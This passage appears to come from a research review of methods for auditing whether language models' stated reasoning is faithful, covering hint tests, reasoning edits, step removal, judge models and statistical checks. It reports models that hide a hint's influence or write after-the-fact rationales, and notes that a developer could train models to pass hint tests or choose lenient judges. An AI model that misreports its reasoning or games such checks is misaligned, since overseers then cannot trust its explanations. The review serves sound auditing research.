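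By Claude's judgement, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints overall. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. But the rate depends heavily on the method of judging. For the professor hint, it was 97% by a keyword search, which counts any mention of the professor, and 54% by Claude, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

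DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. The rates are therefore only comparable between models tested with the same hints and judge.

Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, a test that uses only harmful hints will make them look more open about using hints than they are.

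Pointing the hint at a wrong option has an advantage, though, because a model is less likely to switch by chance to one particular wrong answer than to the right one. In the algebra experiment by Angdembay and colleagues, the hint pointed to the right answer, which the model often reached on another attempt without the hint. An auditor without domain labels doesn't know which options are wrong, but can choose one that the model never picks in repeated runs without the hint.

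A model could get a perfect acknowledgement rate by claiming that every hint influenced it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) therefore also counted false claims of influence. They then trained models to write chains of thought that let another model predict the answer without the hint. On a set of logic problems, a monitoring model reading the chain could detect 87% of influential hints, up from 12%, with a false-positive rate below 3%.

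In one of their questions, the user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and then agreed.

The improvement carried over to new hints in favour of an option, but much less to hints against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Questions with ordinary changes needed separate training, and predictions on them improved by only about two percentage points. A developer could therefore train a model to do well on hint tests while its other explanations remained misleading, so an auditor should change ordinary facts as well.

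Another reason not to rely on hints, according to Mayne and colleagues, is that newer models increasingly ignore them. If a hint doesn't change a model's answer, it can't be used to test whether the model acknowledges what influenced it. The five hints in the table still changed about a third of the answers from the models Young tested.

### An audit of medical reasoning

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. A program edited the questions in six ways:

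- deleting a sentence
- changing the patient's age or sex
- adding an irrelevant fact
- negating a finding, for example from "reports fever" to "does not report fever"
- reversing the severity, for example from "mild" to "severe"
- changing the time scale

They also edited the written reasoning, which is a different test.

For the edits to age, sex, findings and severity, they checked whether the new chain of thought mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed. They could do this for only 11 models because they had not stored the chains of thought from the three closed models. The table shows the share of edits with each outcome, for all 11 models together and for four of them.

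| Model | Mentioned, answer kept | Mentioned, answer changed | Not mentioned, answer kept | Not mentioned, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Meditron-7B | 13.5% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 52.5% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% in the third results column the chain-decoupling rate, and treat it as their main evidence that the reasoning is largely decorative. In one case, they changed a question from acute to chronic mountain sickness, but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. They calculated the 72.9% by matching words. When a model judged the meaning instead, the rate was 74.3%.

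Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, both agreed that the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. It was therefore usually reasonable for a model to keep its answer, and the evidence against the models is that they did not mention the edit.

That is weaker evidence than the 72.9% figure makes it seem. If a patient's age affects neither the correct treatment nor the model's choice, a faithful chain need not mention it. Matton and colleagues score a model favourably when it leaves out a factor that has no effect. The mountain sickness case is more serious because the chain described a different question from the one asked, but the decoupling rate doesn't separate such cases from harmless omissions. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, which they consider a weaker charge than unfaithfulness.

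The last column is better evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The answer changed after 19.5% of the edits, and in about 85% of those cases the chain never mentioned the changed detail. A low decoupling rate can therefore be misleading. Meditron-7B has the lowest rate, but only because its answers so often changed without explanation. Some of these changes may have been reactions to the wording, because across all the edits in the audit, answers changed only slightly more often when an edit altered the clinical content than when it was meant to be harmless.

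The clinicians also judged 75 cases in which the answer had changed. One considered 17.3% of the changes harmful and the other 33.3%, and both considered the change harmful in ten cases (13.3%). In one of these ten, a change to the patient's age or sex led a model to treat signs of sepsis as non-urgent. An auditor could fill in the table above without clinicians, but needs them to judge harm.

### Other explanations for a failed prediction

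An edit may change more than the auditor intended. A wealthier postcode may suggest a more valuable home, so the model may be responding to the home's value rather than the postcode. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are correlated. An edit can also create an impossible case, such as an application in which the debts shrink but the monthly repayments stay the same. When Mayne and colleagues tried the same method on breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients.

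They avoided this by pairing real records that differed in at most two details. A regulator with a year of loan applications could do the same. The combinations of details would be realistic, but when a pair differs in two details, the regulator can't tell which one changed the answer.

Some earlier tests inserted a single word into a sentence and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The researchers who devised one such test acknowledged that a new word can draw the model's attention to another part of the sentence. The model may then change its answer for a reason that has little to do with the inserted word, and a faithful explanation would not mention that word.

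Redundant reasons can make an accurate rationale look false. Suppose a loan applicant has heavy debts and several missed payments, either of which is enough for a refusal, and the rationale cites only the debts. When the auditor removes the debts, the model still refuses because of the missed payments. The rationale was incomplete, but the debts were a real reason. Tests that change one fact at a time can't detect this, so the auditor also needs to remove both facts together. If the model refuses when either is removed alone but approves when both are removed, each was sufficient.

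A wrong prediction may also come from the reader's assumptions rather than a fault in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite a case in which a model compares weights to explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. A reader can't predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without knowing the weight it assigns to the bill. Chen and colleagues asked people to make a prediction only if the explanation implied an answer, but let them fill gaps with their own general knowledge, which may differ from the model's. People also agreed only moderately on what an explanation implied, with a score of 0.50 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with them about as well (0.49), so a model can make these judgements at scale, but neither its judgements nor people's are definitive.

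The test works best when there are only a few possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation states that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded. For long outputs, an auditor can only test specific features, such as whether the summary mentions the ceremony.

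Hints raise a further problem because they can change the answer by changing the reasoning. If a prompt says that a professor favours B, the model may become more likely to produce an argument for B and then choose B because of that argument. Its chain of thought then includes the argument but omits the hint's role in producing it. According to Angdembay and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava showed that hints can influence the answer through the chain even when the chain never mentions them. This supports their objection that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

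### Consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that these tests measure a model's self-consistency rather than the faithfulness of its rationales, because they examine only its outputs. A model might use one internal process to choose an answer and another to explain it, and the two might still agree on every input tested. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

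They also compared existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations rated as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model that mostly ignored the edits, got 0% on some tests and 100% on others. They proposed a measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They think this comes closer to the model's internal workings, but concede that it still measures self-consistency. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, also classes these tests as checks of self-consistency.

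The disagreement between tests is less damaging than it looks, because they check different things and a model can easily pass one and fail another. For example, one test checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word, while another cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes.

The main objection is correct about rationales that pass the check, but it is much weaker for those that fail. If self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, an inconsistency is evidence against a rationale, provided the auditor has ruled out other explanations. Changing an input is also an experiment on the model, not just a comparison of texts. In the loan example, the postcode strongly affected the decision, so a rationale that cites only the debts is misleading regardless of how the model works internally.

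Mayne and colleagues offer the best defence of rationales that pass. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations help only because they sound reasonable, the replacements should help just as much. But in all five families, the models' own explanations gave gains that were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with replacements. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

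The same figures show that this advantage is small. The replacements provided 88% to 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the original model's reasoning. Most of the benefit came from reasons that any competent model might give for the same answer. A high score is therefore useful for predicting a model's decisions, but it is only weak evidence that a particular rationale describes how the model reached its answer.

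Changing the question also leaves much of a chain of thought untested, because a chain is supposed to show the steps the model went through as well as the facts that mattered. If a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 13 and then adds up the perimeter, changing the lengths of the other sides will show that they matter. It won't show whether the model used the 13 it wrote down, which the auditor can only test by changing the 13 itself.

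## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

Suppose an auditor changes the 13 in the triangle problem to 14 and lets the model continue. A model that uses its own written steps will add 5, 12 and 14 and answer 31. If it still answers 30, it either detected the error or didn't rely on the written number. The auditor compares the model's answers before and after the edit, so the test needs no domain labels. The model must continue from the edited reasoning as if the reasoning were its own, and some versions of the test also need answer probabilities.

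### The four original edits

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that researchers still use:

- Early answering: cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: have another model put an error into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: have another model reword the beginning of the chain, in case the exact wording carries hidden information.
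- Filler: replace the whole chain with dots, in case the model only benefits from the extra computing time.

The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four televisions. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. This change shows that its answer depended on the number in the written reasoning.

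To summarise the results of the first two edits, they plotted how often the model kept its answer against how much of the original chain remained, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if the edit never changes the answer, and it approaches 1 if the model needs nearly the whole chain to reach the same answer.

| Questions | Area when cut short | Area with a mistake added | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
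|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 points |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

The full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. The logic row shows that a model can depend on reasoning that hardly improves its accuracy. Paraphrasing barely affected accuracy and filler didn't raise it, so the researchers found little sign of hidden messages or unstated computation.

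Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the larger model's reasoning was less faithful, and suggested that this happens because a more capable model can often answer confidently without writing anything down. But a model that can do a sum without writing may still write the sum down accurately. They acknowledged that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful, and that they had no independent way to know which chains were faithful.

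This gap still matters because researchers use the edits to show that new training methods work. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses early answering and added mistakes, and *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses filler and early answering. If the edits don't measure faithfulness, the reported improvements may be in something else.

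### Removing one step at a time

A later variant removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. For a chain with T steps and an answer a, the score is

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | whole chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

Here a is the model's answer, correct or not. Suppose a model solves the triangle problem in three steps and answers 30.

| Step removed | Probability of answering 30 | Change |
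|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| 5² + 12² = 169 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| √169 = 13 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.15 + 0.30)/3, or about 0.16. Researchers normally take a higher score as a sign of faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on more of the stated steps. But removing the second step changes the probability only a little, partly because the third step repeats the 13. Removing one item at a time understates the importance of anything the text repeats, as with the loan applicant who had two good reasons for a refusal.

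### Sufficient, complete and necessary reasoning

Step removal tests only whether the model needs its reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, argue that a faithful chain has to meet three conditions:

1. It is sufficient if someone who reads only the chain can work out the answer. The measure is the entropy of a second model's answer, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 if that model is certain.
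2. It is complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer once the chain is known. The measure compares the model's answers when it can use both texts with its answers when it can't use the prompt.
3. It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer. The measure compares the model's answers when it can use both texts with its answers when it can't use the chain.

Both comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the postcode example. They compute it between the model's answers with both texts and its answers with one of them blocked.

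Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the perimeter is 32. The model writes a chain of steps that add up to 30 but answers 32 with a probability of 0.95. Without the prompt, that probability falls to 0.20. Treating all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), or 1.34, so the chain is far from complete. With the prompt but without the chain, the probability of 32 is still 0.93 and the divergence is only 0.003, so the chain is hardly necessary. It would still count as sufficient, because a second model reading the steps would be confident of an answer, even though that answer would be 30.

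Jia and colleagues block a text by cutting the network's internal links from the answer to that text. Someone without control of the network would have to delete the text instead, which is not quite the same. Wang and colleagues point out that the model had the prompt as input while it wrote the chain, so the internal values it stored for the chain can still carry information from the prompt. The answer may then depend on those values rather than on the words a reader sees.

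A second version of the completeness and necessity measures uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each word would affect the answer. It compares the prompt's share of this sensitivity with the chain's share. This version requires access to the model's weights.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other AI models judged that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged the hint's influence, against 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful. The agreement is weak support for the entropy and gradient measures, because a random ranking of two models would be right half the time. The reversal is more informative, because step removal also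 gave a reversed ranking when researchers compared it with human labels.

### Human labels for an unobservable process

Those labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, the collection by Shen and colleagues that also contains the coma example. They gave 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and advanced biomedicine to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

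The annotators could not observe how the models computed their answers, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Their instructions were to ignore whether the answer was correct. About 42% of the unfaithful chains looked like justifications of an answer the model had already chosen, for example because they argued for one option and hardly discussed the others. Another 58% had breaks in the reasoning. The two most common signs were skipped steps (24%) and one-sided explanations (20%).

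These signs justify suspicion, but each has an innocent explanation. A model may skip a step because it is obvious, or discuss only one option because the others are clearly wrong. In one case, a model had to identify a "Bernie" from New York who became famous for a controversial act in the mid-1980s. It correctly chose Goetz, but its reasoning described a woman biting a man on the subway. The annotators marked the reasoning unfaithful because it considered several candidates and gave no reason for the final choice. The story is false, but the model may still have relied on it, in which case that part of the reasoning would be faithful.

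Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against these labels, including random guessing and a simple measure of how predictable the text was. Others applied the edits or tracked answer probabilities. Two were language models prompted to judge the reasoning. One checked each step for errors, and the other assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain. This table shows how well some detectors agreed with the annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

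| Detector | Logic, Llama | Logic, Qwen | Algebra, Llama | Algebra, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Removing steps | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Early answering | −0.11 | −0.15 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Judge, step by step | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Judge, whole chain | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

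Random guessing scored as low as −0.15, so small differences in this table mean little. The edits worked best on Llama's algebra, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because each step of a calculation uses the one before. In subjects such as biomedicine, an edit often changes a sentence that the conclusion doesn't need.

Their main results use the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. This score can make a poor test look useful. On Llama's answers about common misconceptions, early answering had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.43 for random guessing, but its agreement with the annotators was −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

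### Different results for right and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed a later release of the collection, using step-removal scores for 633 chains from Llama and Qwen. Used as intended, the score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), meaning that a random unfaithful chain scored as more faithful than a random faithful one about 65% of the time.

Flagging every wrong answer, which requires domain labels, had an AUROC of 0.696 on the same chains, higher than any of the edit-based or other automatic measures. In this release, 69% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 52% in the earlier one. A measure could therefore score well on this collection just by detecting wrong answers.

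Angdembay and colleagues scored the detectors separately on right and wrong answers to remove that advantage. The judge's figures below come from all 1,303 labelled chains, and the others from the 633.

| Detector | AUROC, all answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Change in answer probabilities from step to step | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
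| Number of steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Prompted AI judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

None of the automatic measures was clearly better than chance on wrong answers, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, such as an AUROC of up to about 0.60 for step removal. The measure of unsupported steps works on right answers mostly because unfaithful chains tend to be longer. When the researchers divided it by the number of steps, its performance fell to about chance.

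Reversing the step-removal score would give an AUROC of 0.667 on right answers. But an auditor without faithfulness labels could not know to reverse it, and doing so would barely help on wrong answers.

### Why step removal points the wrong way

The reversal appears to come mainly from the faithful chains with right answers, whose step-removal scores averaged 0.230. The averages for the other three groups were higher and close together: 0.371 for faithful chains with wrong answers, 0.397 for unfaithful chains with wrong answers and 0.405 for unfaithful chains with right answers.

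Angdembay and colleagues propose that a model that has really solved a problem can rebuild a missing step. If the auditor deletes "√169 = 13" from the triangle solution, a capable model works it out again and still answers 30, so the score is low and its reasoning looks unfaithful. When the reasoning is a rationalisation, the answer may depend more on the written text. On the algebra problem, Llama first answered E, which was wrong, and produced a derivation of B only after a hint. If the auditor deletes a line of that derivation and asks again without the hint, the model may go back to E, which would give a high score and make the invented derivation look faithful.

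Angdembay and colleagues tested this on chains where a hint had changed the answer without appearing in the text. Step removal again ranked the chains in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the genuine chains came from problems the models had solved without a hint, so they were expected to score low. The researchers therefore treat the result as support for their explanation, not as independent proof that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

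The explanation is also incomplete. A model that settles on an answer before it starts writing should be able to repeat that answer with half the text missing, as Lanham and colleagues assumed. Deleting steps should change the answer only if whatever produced it, such as a hint in the prompt or a lucky guess, is gone. Step removal might therefore work as intended on a model with a stable hidden bias but give the opposite result on a model that follows a passing cue. Neither the human labels nor the hint experiment separates these cases.

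The safest interpretation is that step removal measures how much a model needs its written text. This need depends heavily on how hard the problem is for the model, which would also explain why Lanham and colleagues found less dependence in larger models and on easier questions.

### Prompting another model to judge

The judge in the reanalysis, GPT-4o-mini, was given a definition of unfaithful reasoning and scored each chain from 0 to 100 without access to the correct answer. It was the only detector to outperform knowledge of the errors, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.703 on the same 1,303 chains. An auditor could run it on stored outputs without querying the original model.

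On wrong answers, it reached 0.880 in algebra but only 0.60 to 0.64 in the other three domains. In biomedicine, the domain closest to a medical regulator's work, it reached 0.636 on wrong answers and 0.714 on right ones. It also tended to rate wrong answers as more unfaithful, so part of its overall success came from detecting errors. Detectors that read internal activations found some further signal in Llama's wrong answers, but few outsiders could use these detectors.

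A more basic problem is that the judge and the annotators read the same text and looked for similar signs, such as unexplained jumps and one-sided arguments. A high AUROC therefore shows that the judge agrees with expert readers, but not that it can detect a problem in a smooth derivation like B's, where the evidence lies outside the text.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tests judges on flaws that the researchers planted. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, then either replaced a step with one that did not follow from the others or deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. The ranking of the judges depended on the task, so an auditor can't assume that a judge that is good at finding bad steps will also notice missing ones. Both kinds of flaw are visible in the text, so a judge could find them all without being able to detect a hidden influence.

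Judging methods can also measure different things, as Young's two methods did for the professor hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that, for the same 10,276 answers, keywords combined with a panel of models rated 82.6% of the chains as faithful, keywords alone 74.4%, and Claude 69.7%. For one model, the gap between the panel and Claude was 30.6 percentage points. A developer could therefore make a model appear more faithful by choosing a more lenient judge.

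More capable models may be harder to judge. In the original benchmark, the whole-chain judge had an F1 of 0.76 for Qwen's answers about misconceptions, but only 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.51 for Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful chains. F1 also tends to fall when fewer chains are unfaithful, which may explain part of the drop.

### Disagreement over what counts as the truth

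Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided human labels by controlling the facts a model relies on. For a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", they made two altered versions of a model, one with the false fact that Berlin is the capital and the other with the false fact that London is. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

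They scored each measure by how often it preferred the faithful explanation to the unfaithful one. The first version of their study, from February 2025, covers two small models and four tasks, giving eight results for each edit.

| Edit | Lowest result | Highest result | Average | Results above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 2 of 8 |
| Filler | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 4 of 8 |
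| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 8 of 8 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable method, but only five of its eight results were significantly above 0.5 and none was higher than 0.61. Filler and early answering had the best single results, 0.82 and 0.75, on fact checking with Qwen, but scored only 0.28 and 0.42 on the same task with Google's Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting a text short can leave strange or incomplete sentences, which may themselves cause a model to change its answer. Paraphrasing leaves normal text, which may be why its results were steadier.

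Other researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this study. Wang and colleagues chose filler and early answering because, they say, the study shows these are among the most reliable measures. Angdembay and colleagues cite it as evidence that well-known measures often do no better than chance. Wang and colleagues may be relying on the version that appeared later in 2025, but the first version supports Angdembay and colleagues' reading.

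The planted facts are not perfect labels either. To check whether a model had learned a false fact, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether it gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on an analogy task, so the labels for the analogy task are doubtful. The researchers also supplied most of the explanations themselves, and a measure that works on short supplied sentences may not work on a long chain of reasoning that the model wrote.

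According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) also found AUROCs below 0.5 for related edit-based measures, using labels they had constructed. The studies described above used different kinds of truth:

| Study | What made a rationale unfaithful | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | No independent label | Could not check the edits |
| Angdembay and colleagues, human labels | Two experts found signs of it in the text | Step removal reversed (0.349) |
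| Angdembay and colleagues, hints | The answer changed with a hint that the text omitted | Step removal reversed (0.251 and 0.389) |
| Jia and colleagues | AI judges found no acknowledgement of an influential hint | One necessity measure reversed, gradients correct |
| Zaman and Srivastava | The explanation fitted a fact planted in another version of the model | Most edits near chance, paraphrasing slightly better |

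These results conflict less than they seem to. Zaman and Srivastava compared two explanations of the same answer to the same question, so difficulty was the same for both. Angdembay and colleagues compared chains from different questions, where an easy problem gives a low score even if the chain is faithful. An auditor with a year of a model's outputs would also be comparing chains from different questions, so the reversal is the more relevant warning. The auditor could reduce the effect of difficulty by comparing several chains for one question, but would still need to check whether a higher score indicates a more or less faithful chain for that model.

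Results also depend on whether the score uses probabilities. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the result for filler on Qwen's fact checking fell from 0.82 to 0.01. They counted ties as failures, and most pairs tied because neither edit changed the answer. An auditor who can't see probabilities should therefore run each edited chain many times and count the answers.

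Edits are most informative when the auditor can predict a specific result. Suppose a lender's model writes that an applicant's debts are too high and refuses the loan. The auditor changes the debt figure in the reasoning from £30,000 to £5,000, leaves the application alone, and lets the model continue. If the model now approves the loan, the written figure affected the decision. But the applicant's postcode may have led the model to write about debts, and editing the finished text can't reveal that influence.

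## Statistical patterns across many rationales

An auditor with thousands of rationales can look for patterns that don't show in any single one, as Simonsohn and Carlisle did with research data. Their tests worked because people who fabricate data are bad at imitating chance and forget how variables should relate. Models may have different weaknesses, so the auditor first needs to know what those are.

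### How models handle numbers and surveys

Models are also bad at choosing randomly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open-weight models give each whole number when asked for a random one. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the choice less even in all 15 models that had usable versions from before and after it. Like people, most tuned models prefer 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. They almost never choose the first or last number in a range, and multiples of 10 typically get no more than 12% of the probability that an even spread would give them.

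On larger ranges, the favourite number differs between models. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found that Qwen3-4B put 79% of its probability on 17 when choosing from 1 to 30, while Qwen3-8B was split between 15 and 17. They do not establish where such preferences come from. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports a preference for small digits, even on tasks where each digit is correct equally often.

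Language models often fail to sample from a distribution even when explicitly told to. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 statistical distributions. When a model wrote many numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

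Simulated survey respondents are more alike than real ones. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, party and other traits of real Americans and asked them the same survey questions. Within each party, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 41% to 91% of that of the real answers. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) also found much lower variance in simulated answers than in human ones under every condition. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models reproduced people's average preferences for instant noodles, but not how much the quantities bought varied from person to person.

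These simulated respondents had too much correlation, but models can also leave out correlations, as human fabricators tend to do. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 datasets that GPT-4o invented for fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 found signs of fabrication, including repeated last digits, wrongly calculated ages and almost no correlation between variables that should be related. Some other datasets the model generated passed the checks as authentic.

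Models leave statistical traces, but these may not separate fabricated rationales from faithful ones. In research fraud, the genuine numbers come from patients or participants, while a researcher invents the false ones. The same model writes both faithful and fabricated rationales, so both will show its habits, and an unusual pattern may show only that a model wrote the text, which the auditor already knows. The most useful reference sample is therefore a set of rationales from the same model that the auditor has good reason to think faithful, such as planted controls.

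### Four tests that could carry over

Many forensic tests have no useful counterpart for rationales. GRIM and the digit tests need means or long lists of measurements, which rationales rarely contain, and Carlisle's method needs randomised groups. Four other ideas carry over better, but each needs a null model, which describes the results expected under a stated assumption.

| Pattern | Forensic counterpart | Statistic | Null model | Tried on rationales? |
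|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little variation | Standard deviations that are too similar | Entropy of the main reasons in repeated runs | The variation in faithful rationales from the same model | No, but related methods look for too much variation |
| Missing association | Prices for two similar T-shirts | Correlation between stated confidence and agreement across runs | Confidence scores shuffled among cases | Measured, but not as a test for fabrication |
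| One-sided evidence | Effects that are too large | Share of rationales with nothing against the answer, in close and clear cases | The labels "close" and "clear" shuffled among cases | Only in related forms |
| Recycled wording | Near-duplicate interviews | Similarity of rationales for similar and different cases | Rationales shuffled among cases | Reuse measured, but not as a test for fabrication |

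In investigating fraud, Simonsohn treated chance as the innocent explanation and showed that it was very unlikely to have produced the figures. The three tests that use shuffling reverse this logic. Shuffling imitates a model whose text is unrelated to the case, so a batch is suspicious if it looks like chance. However, a small batch or a noisy measure will look like chance too.

### Variation across repeated runs

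Suppose an auditor runs one refused loan application through a model 20 times. The main reason is debt in 10 rationales, low income in 6 and missed payments in 4. The entropy of these reasons is 1.03 nats. It would be 0 if all 20 rationales gave debt as the main reason.

Simonsohn could calculate how much standard deviations should vary by chance, but no theory predicts how much faithful reasons should vary. For example, an applicant with one overwhelming problem should get the same reason every time. Variation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Bang and colleagues raised it to make their simulated respondents less alike, the respondents also answered repeated questions less consistently.

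Agreement can have other irrelevant causes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. One model tended to avoid option D whatever it contained.

Fabricated reasons don't necessarily vary less than faithful ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding numbers by the schoolbook method was false, but a model could easily repeat it every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, gave several dates for the same film to support the same answer. An auditor therefore can't know in advance whether to look for too little variation or too much.

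The closest tested methods are too broad in what they detect. For *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then write each one 20 more times. Another model judged whether each new version supported each sentence in the original passage, and a sentence's score was the share of versions that didn't support it. People had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly inaccurate, so about 73% of random flags would be correct. With the best version of the method, an average of 93% of flags were correct across all levels of sensitivity.

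Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, took the meaning of whole answers into account. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

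A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, it would be 0.67. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The method can still group answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported uncertainty.

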